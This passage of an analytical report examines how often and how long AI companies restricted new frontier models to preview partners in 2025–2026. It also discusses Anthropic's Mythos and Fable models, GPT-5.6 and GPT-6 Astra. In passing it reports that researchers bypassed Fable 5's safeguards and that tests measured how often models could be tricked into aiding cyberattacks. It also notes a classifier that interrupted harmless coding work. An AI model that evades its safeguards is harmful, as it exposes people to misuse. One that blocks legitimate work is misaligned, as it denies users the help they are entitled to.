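Here n is the number of past launches and k is the number that companies staged. In an invented example, if companies had staged none of eight launches, the chance that they would stage the ninth would be (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. The rule in effect adds two imaginary launches to the list, one staged and one open to everyone.

The rule assumes that the chance of a preview is the same at every launch and that one launch doesn't affect the next. It also starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. When the rule is applied to the real record, its answer depends on which launches are included.

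| Past launches counted | Staged | Total | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| Segreto's flagship text models of 2025, if only o3 had a preview | 1 | 24 | 8% |
| Models in the combined table released in 2025 | 1 | 7 | 22% |
| All models in the combined table after ChatGPT | 6 | 16 | 39% |

Every figure is below one half, so a same-day launch was the best single guess on any of these lists.

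The chance of at least one preview in the coming year was much higher than the chance of one at the next launch. After n launches without a preview, the chance that the next m will also have none is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). In the invented example, with 24 more launches to come, that is 9/33, or 27%. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance of a preview at the next launch should therefore have given a 73% chance of at least one in a year as busy as 2025, so one restricted launch in 2026 would not have been a surprise.

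### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which is known for its security.

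Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview from the start. It hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and it planned to test these first on a less dangerous model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. That slightly overstates the change, since GPT-3 also began with selected users, though OpenAI presented that restriction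 as a beta rather than ruling out a general release.

Anthropic released a public model of the same class anyway, on 9 June. It launched one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards, was for the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Classifiers in Fable 5 route requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

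How long the public waited depends on what counts as the model.

| Reading | Preview began | Open to everyone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 as a model of its own | – | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| The Mythos class, with safeguards | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| The version with cyber safeguards lifted | 7 April 2026 | Still limited in October 2026 | Over 180 |

If we go strictly by the model's name, the interval is zero. Some customers, including the payments company Stripe, had tested Fable 5 privately, but under the dating rule private use doesn't start the interval.

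The 63-day reading is closest to how the combined table treats Sora and o3, which OpenAI also changed between preview and release. It is the best figure for someone who wanted the model's general abilities under any name. It understates how long outsiders had used such a model, because many partners had worked with Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

The unguarded version is still not on general sale, so the interval has not ended for a bank that wants to know when anyone will be able to buy it. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals access to models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

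### A general release withdrawn after three days

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

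The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would all but stop companies from launching new ones. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

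Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its position has some outside support. Its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a much broader bypass in a short test before the release.

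Anthropic then trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

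The length of the interval depends on how the suspension is treated. Ending the interval on 9 June gives 63 days for the Mythos class and treats the suspension as a separate event, as with Gemini 2.5, whose interval didn't reopen when Google later restricted the model. Ending it on 1 July gives 85 days but ignores the three days when anyone could already buy and misuse Fable 5. Counting only the days without public access gives 82.

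The first count correctly measures how long Anthropic watched a limited group of users before opening access to everyone. It would mislead a business that built Fable 5 into a product on launch day, because the model worked for only about three of the next 22 days. Such a business also needs to estimate the chance that a model will become unavailable after launch. The record up to 2025 was almost no help with this, since no government had forced the worldwide withdrawal of any of the 20 models in the combined table.

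### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI received a separate request from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

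OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI widened the preview just before the public launch on 9 July, which the government had permitted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The interval was 13 days.

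The request came in the same month as an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order required federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). The order is separate from the export controls on Anthropic, which were compulsory.

A review of this kind doesn't have to lengthen the preview interval. Government testers are looking for dangers, not using the model for their own purposes, so their 30 days count as testing rather than preview. A company could complete the review and then release the model to everyone at once. GPT-5.6 had a preview because the government also wanted a say in who the first customers were.

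The case led The Decoder to question how voluntary the review really was. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but a rival had just lost its best model overnight, which would have made refusing look risky. The Information wrote of a "new normal" for companies about to release their most advanced models.

OpenAI objected to that prospect on the day the preview began. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the public, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company went along with it as the quickest way to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable procedure.

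Supporters of the restriction could answer that a 13-day delay is a small burden if the model might help attackers. It's hard to judge how much protection the delay added. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, and it rated the model below "Critical", the highest level for cyber capability in its safety rules. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI continued testing during the preview, partly to learn how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

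### Releases and delays from August to November

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was delayed before anyone outside the company could use it. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

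On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had used the delay to strengthen its protections. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitoring.

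OpenAI launched Astra for a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A day later, an OpenAI executive wrote that it had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers, Notebookcheck reported. Anyone could buy that plan, so the preview interval was one day. The interval starts at the launch, although the public had known about the slowdown since at least 10 August, 24 days earlier.

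As with Mythos, one part of the model stayed restricted. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a separate programme.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that should have come next, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, also attributed the decision to internal tests of safety and alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model of the same generation, on 26 October, and its release notes label the model generally available.

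GPT-6.1 Astra never entered preview, so a list of preview intervals would omit it, even though it is the clearest case in the record of a company holding back a model over safety. The list would still include models that are in preview but not yet generally available, as unfinished cases.

| Launch in 2026 | Preview began | Open to everyone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class, ending with Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June | 63 |
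| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | Never released | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | October | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Uncertain | November | Uncertain |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | November | Probably 0 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon fits the forecast of a same-day launch. In November, Anthropic again introduced a public version, Fable 5.2, together with a restricted one, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable as a model for the hardest office work and coding.

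GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol, another model of that generation, to the ordinary chat window for paying users by 23 November. Sol's date does not show who could use Astra first, so this report gives no figure for Astra.

### Publicity and scarce capacity

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public may also have served as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has accused Anthropic of using safety to promote itself. Calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, and the first users of Mythos Preview included some of the world's richest potential customers.

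The best reply is that outsiders could check part of Anthropic's case. The maintainers of OpenBSD and other affected software had already fixed the flaws Anthropic described. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text without revealing its contents. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company had those details in April. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

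The main evidence for scarce capacity is the difference in prices. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, or 60% less. If capacity was scarce, we would expect a cheaper model to arrive on the day access opened, as Fable 5 did. Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 among its subscribers, promising to make the model a standard part of their plans only when the company had enough capacity.

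But a company short of chips can raise its price or cap each person's use, and Anthropic did both with other customers in June while still accepting new ones. In April, nobody could buy access at any price, and the organisations that got access were those with critical software to repair. Judging by the questions about motive, safety was the main reason for the Mythos preview and capacity probably contributed, but it is impossible to tell whether marketing did.

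Publicity is a weak explanation for GPT-5.6's limited preview, since OpenAI complained about the restriction in the same post that announced the model. It better explains the preview of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced as possibly the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got Astra first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, but a one-day head start is far too short to repair much software. The continuing limits on Astra's advanced cyber abilities are therefore better evidence of caution than the preview is.

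The delay cost OpenAI something, since it gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they had to wait for Astra, according to Notebookcheck. But Plus subscribers got the model only in OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for coding, and needed the more expensive Pro plan to use it in ordinary chat. That restriction looks more like a way to ration access or sell Pro plans than a safety measure.

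### Why the forecast missed

The forecast was fairly accurate about the share of launches. If companies launched 24 flagship text models in 2026, the number Segreto counted for 2025, the three known previews make up 12.5%, close to the 10% in the invented example. The forecast still missed because companies previewed the most capable models, which people most wanted to predict.

The rule of succession assumes that the chance of a preview is the same at every launch. New capabilities made that assumption false. No model on the 2025 list resembled one that could find thousands of serious flaws in the world's software, so the ease of those earlier releases was a poor guide to how companies would release such a model.

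The rule failed again when the government took on a new role. Up to 2025, no government had delayed the general release of any of the 20 models, so the rule would have put the chance of a government delaying the next one at 1 in 22, or about 5%. A forecaster might have raised that a little because officials were taking more interest in AI, but no way of sorting the past cases could have produced a high figure.

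Sorting the models by danger instead of date would have helped with the first problem. Developers treated eight models in the combined table as serious new misuse risks: GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL·E 2, GPT-4, Sora, Voice Engine, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

| | Models released in 2025 | Models with a serious new misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Had a preview | 1 of 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Chance for the next, by the rule | 22% | 60% |
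| Median preview | 117 days (o3 only) | 298 days |

The second group is much better for predicting whether Mythos Preview would be restricted, but much worse for predicting how long the public would wait, since the three previews of 2026 lasted 63 days, 13 days and one day. Google's two Deep Think previews of 2025, which lasted up to 73 and 16 days, were closer. A forecaster could have used a model's danger to predict whether it would have a preview, and recent cases to predict the preview's length.

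This advice is easier to give in hindsight, because someone who knows what happened in 2026 may decide which models count as dangerous in a way that would have predicted it. The three models in the group that were generally available on their first day are all text models, and two are from 2025. A forecaster who looked only at dangerous text models since 2023 would have found no previews in three launches and estimated a 20% chance of one at the next.

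Those three differ from Mythos Preview in that their developers believed they had adequate safeguards by launch day. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI reused existing biological safeguards for GPT-5. In April 2026, Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted for Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, and it released Fable 5 once it thought it had them. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a company has a safeguard ready for the particular danger its tests have found than to ask how dangerous the model is.

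Voice Engine was also a precedent for Anthropic selling Fable 5 while restricting Mythos 5. OpenAI let the public use Voice Engine's ready-made voices for years but restricted the ability to copy new ones. A careful reader in 2025 could have predicted that a company would release the safer part of a dangerous model and keep the rest closed for a long time.

The information needed for a forecast is hard to get early enough. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities on the day its preview began, too late to forecast whether the model would have a limited preview. OpenAI gave several weeks' notice with Astra, but only because it had publicly slowed the work.

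### The next forecast

Companies' own statements about release timing were unusually accurate in 2026. OpenAI promised GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks" and opened it after 13 days. It promised Astra within days and delivered it to Plus subscribers after one day. Earlier statements about Bard and the GPT-3 beta were far too optimistic. The companies may have become better at planning after three years of practice, or they may have made these promises only when the models were nearly ready.

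On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these decisions, and he gave no date for ending the release pause.

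A same-day launch is therefore a poor guess for how soon the public will get Anthropic's next frontier model, but the preview interval could still be zero. If Anthropic gives the model to selected partners while it works on the filters, the interval will start when they get access and may last for months. If it withholds the model from all outsiders until the filters are ready and then releases it to everyone at once, the interval will be zero, however long the public has waited.
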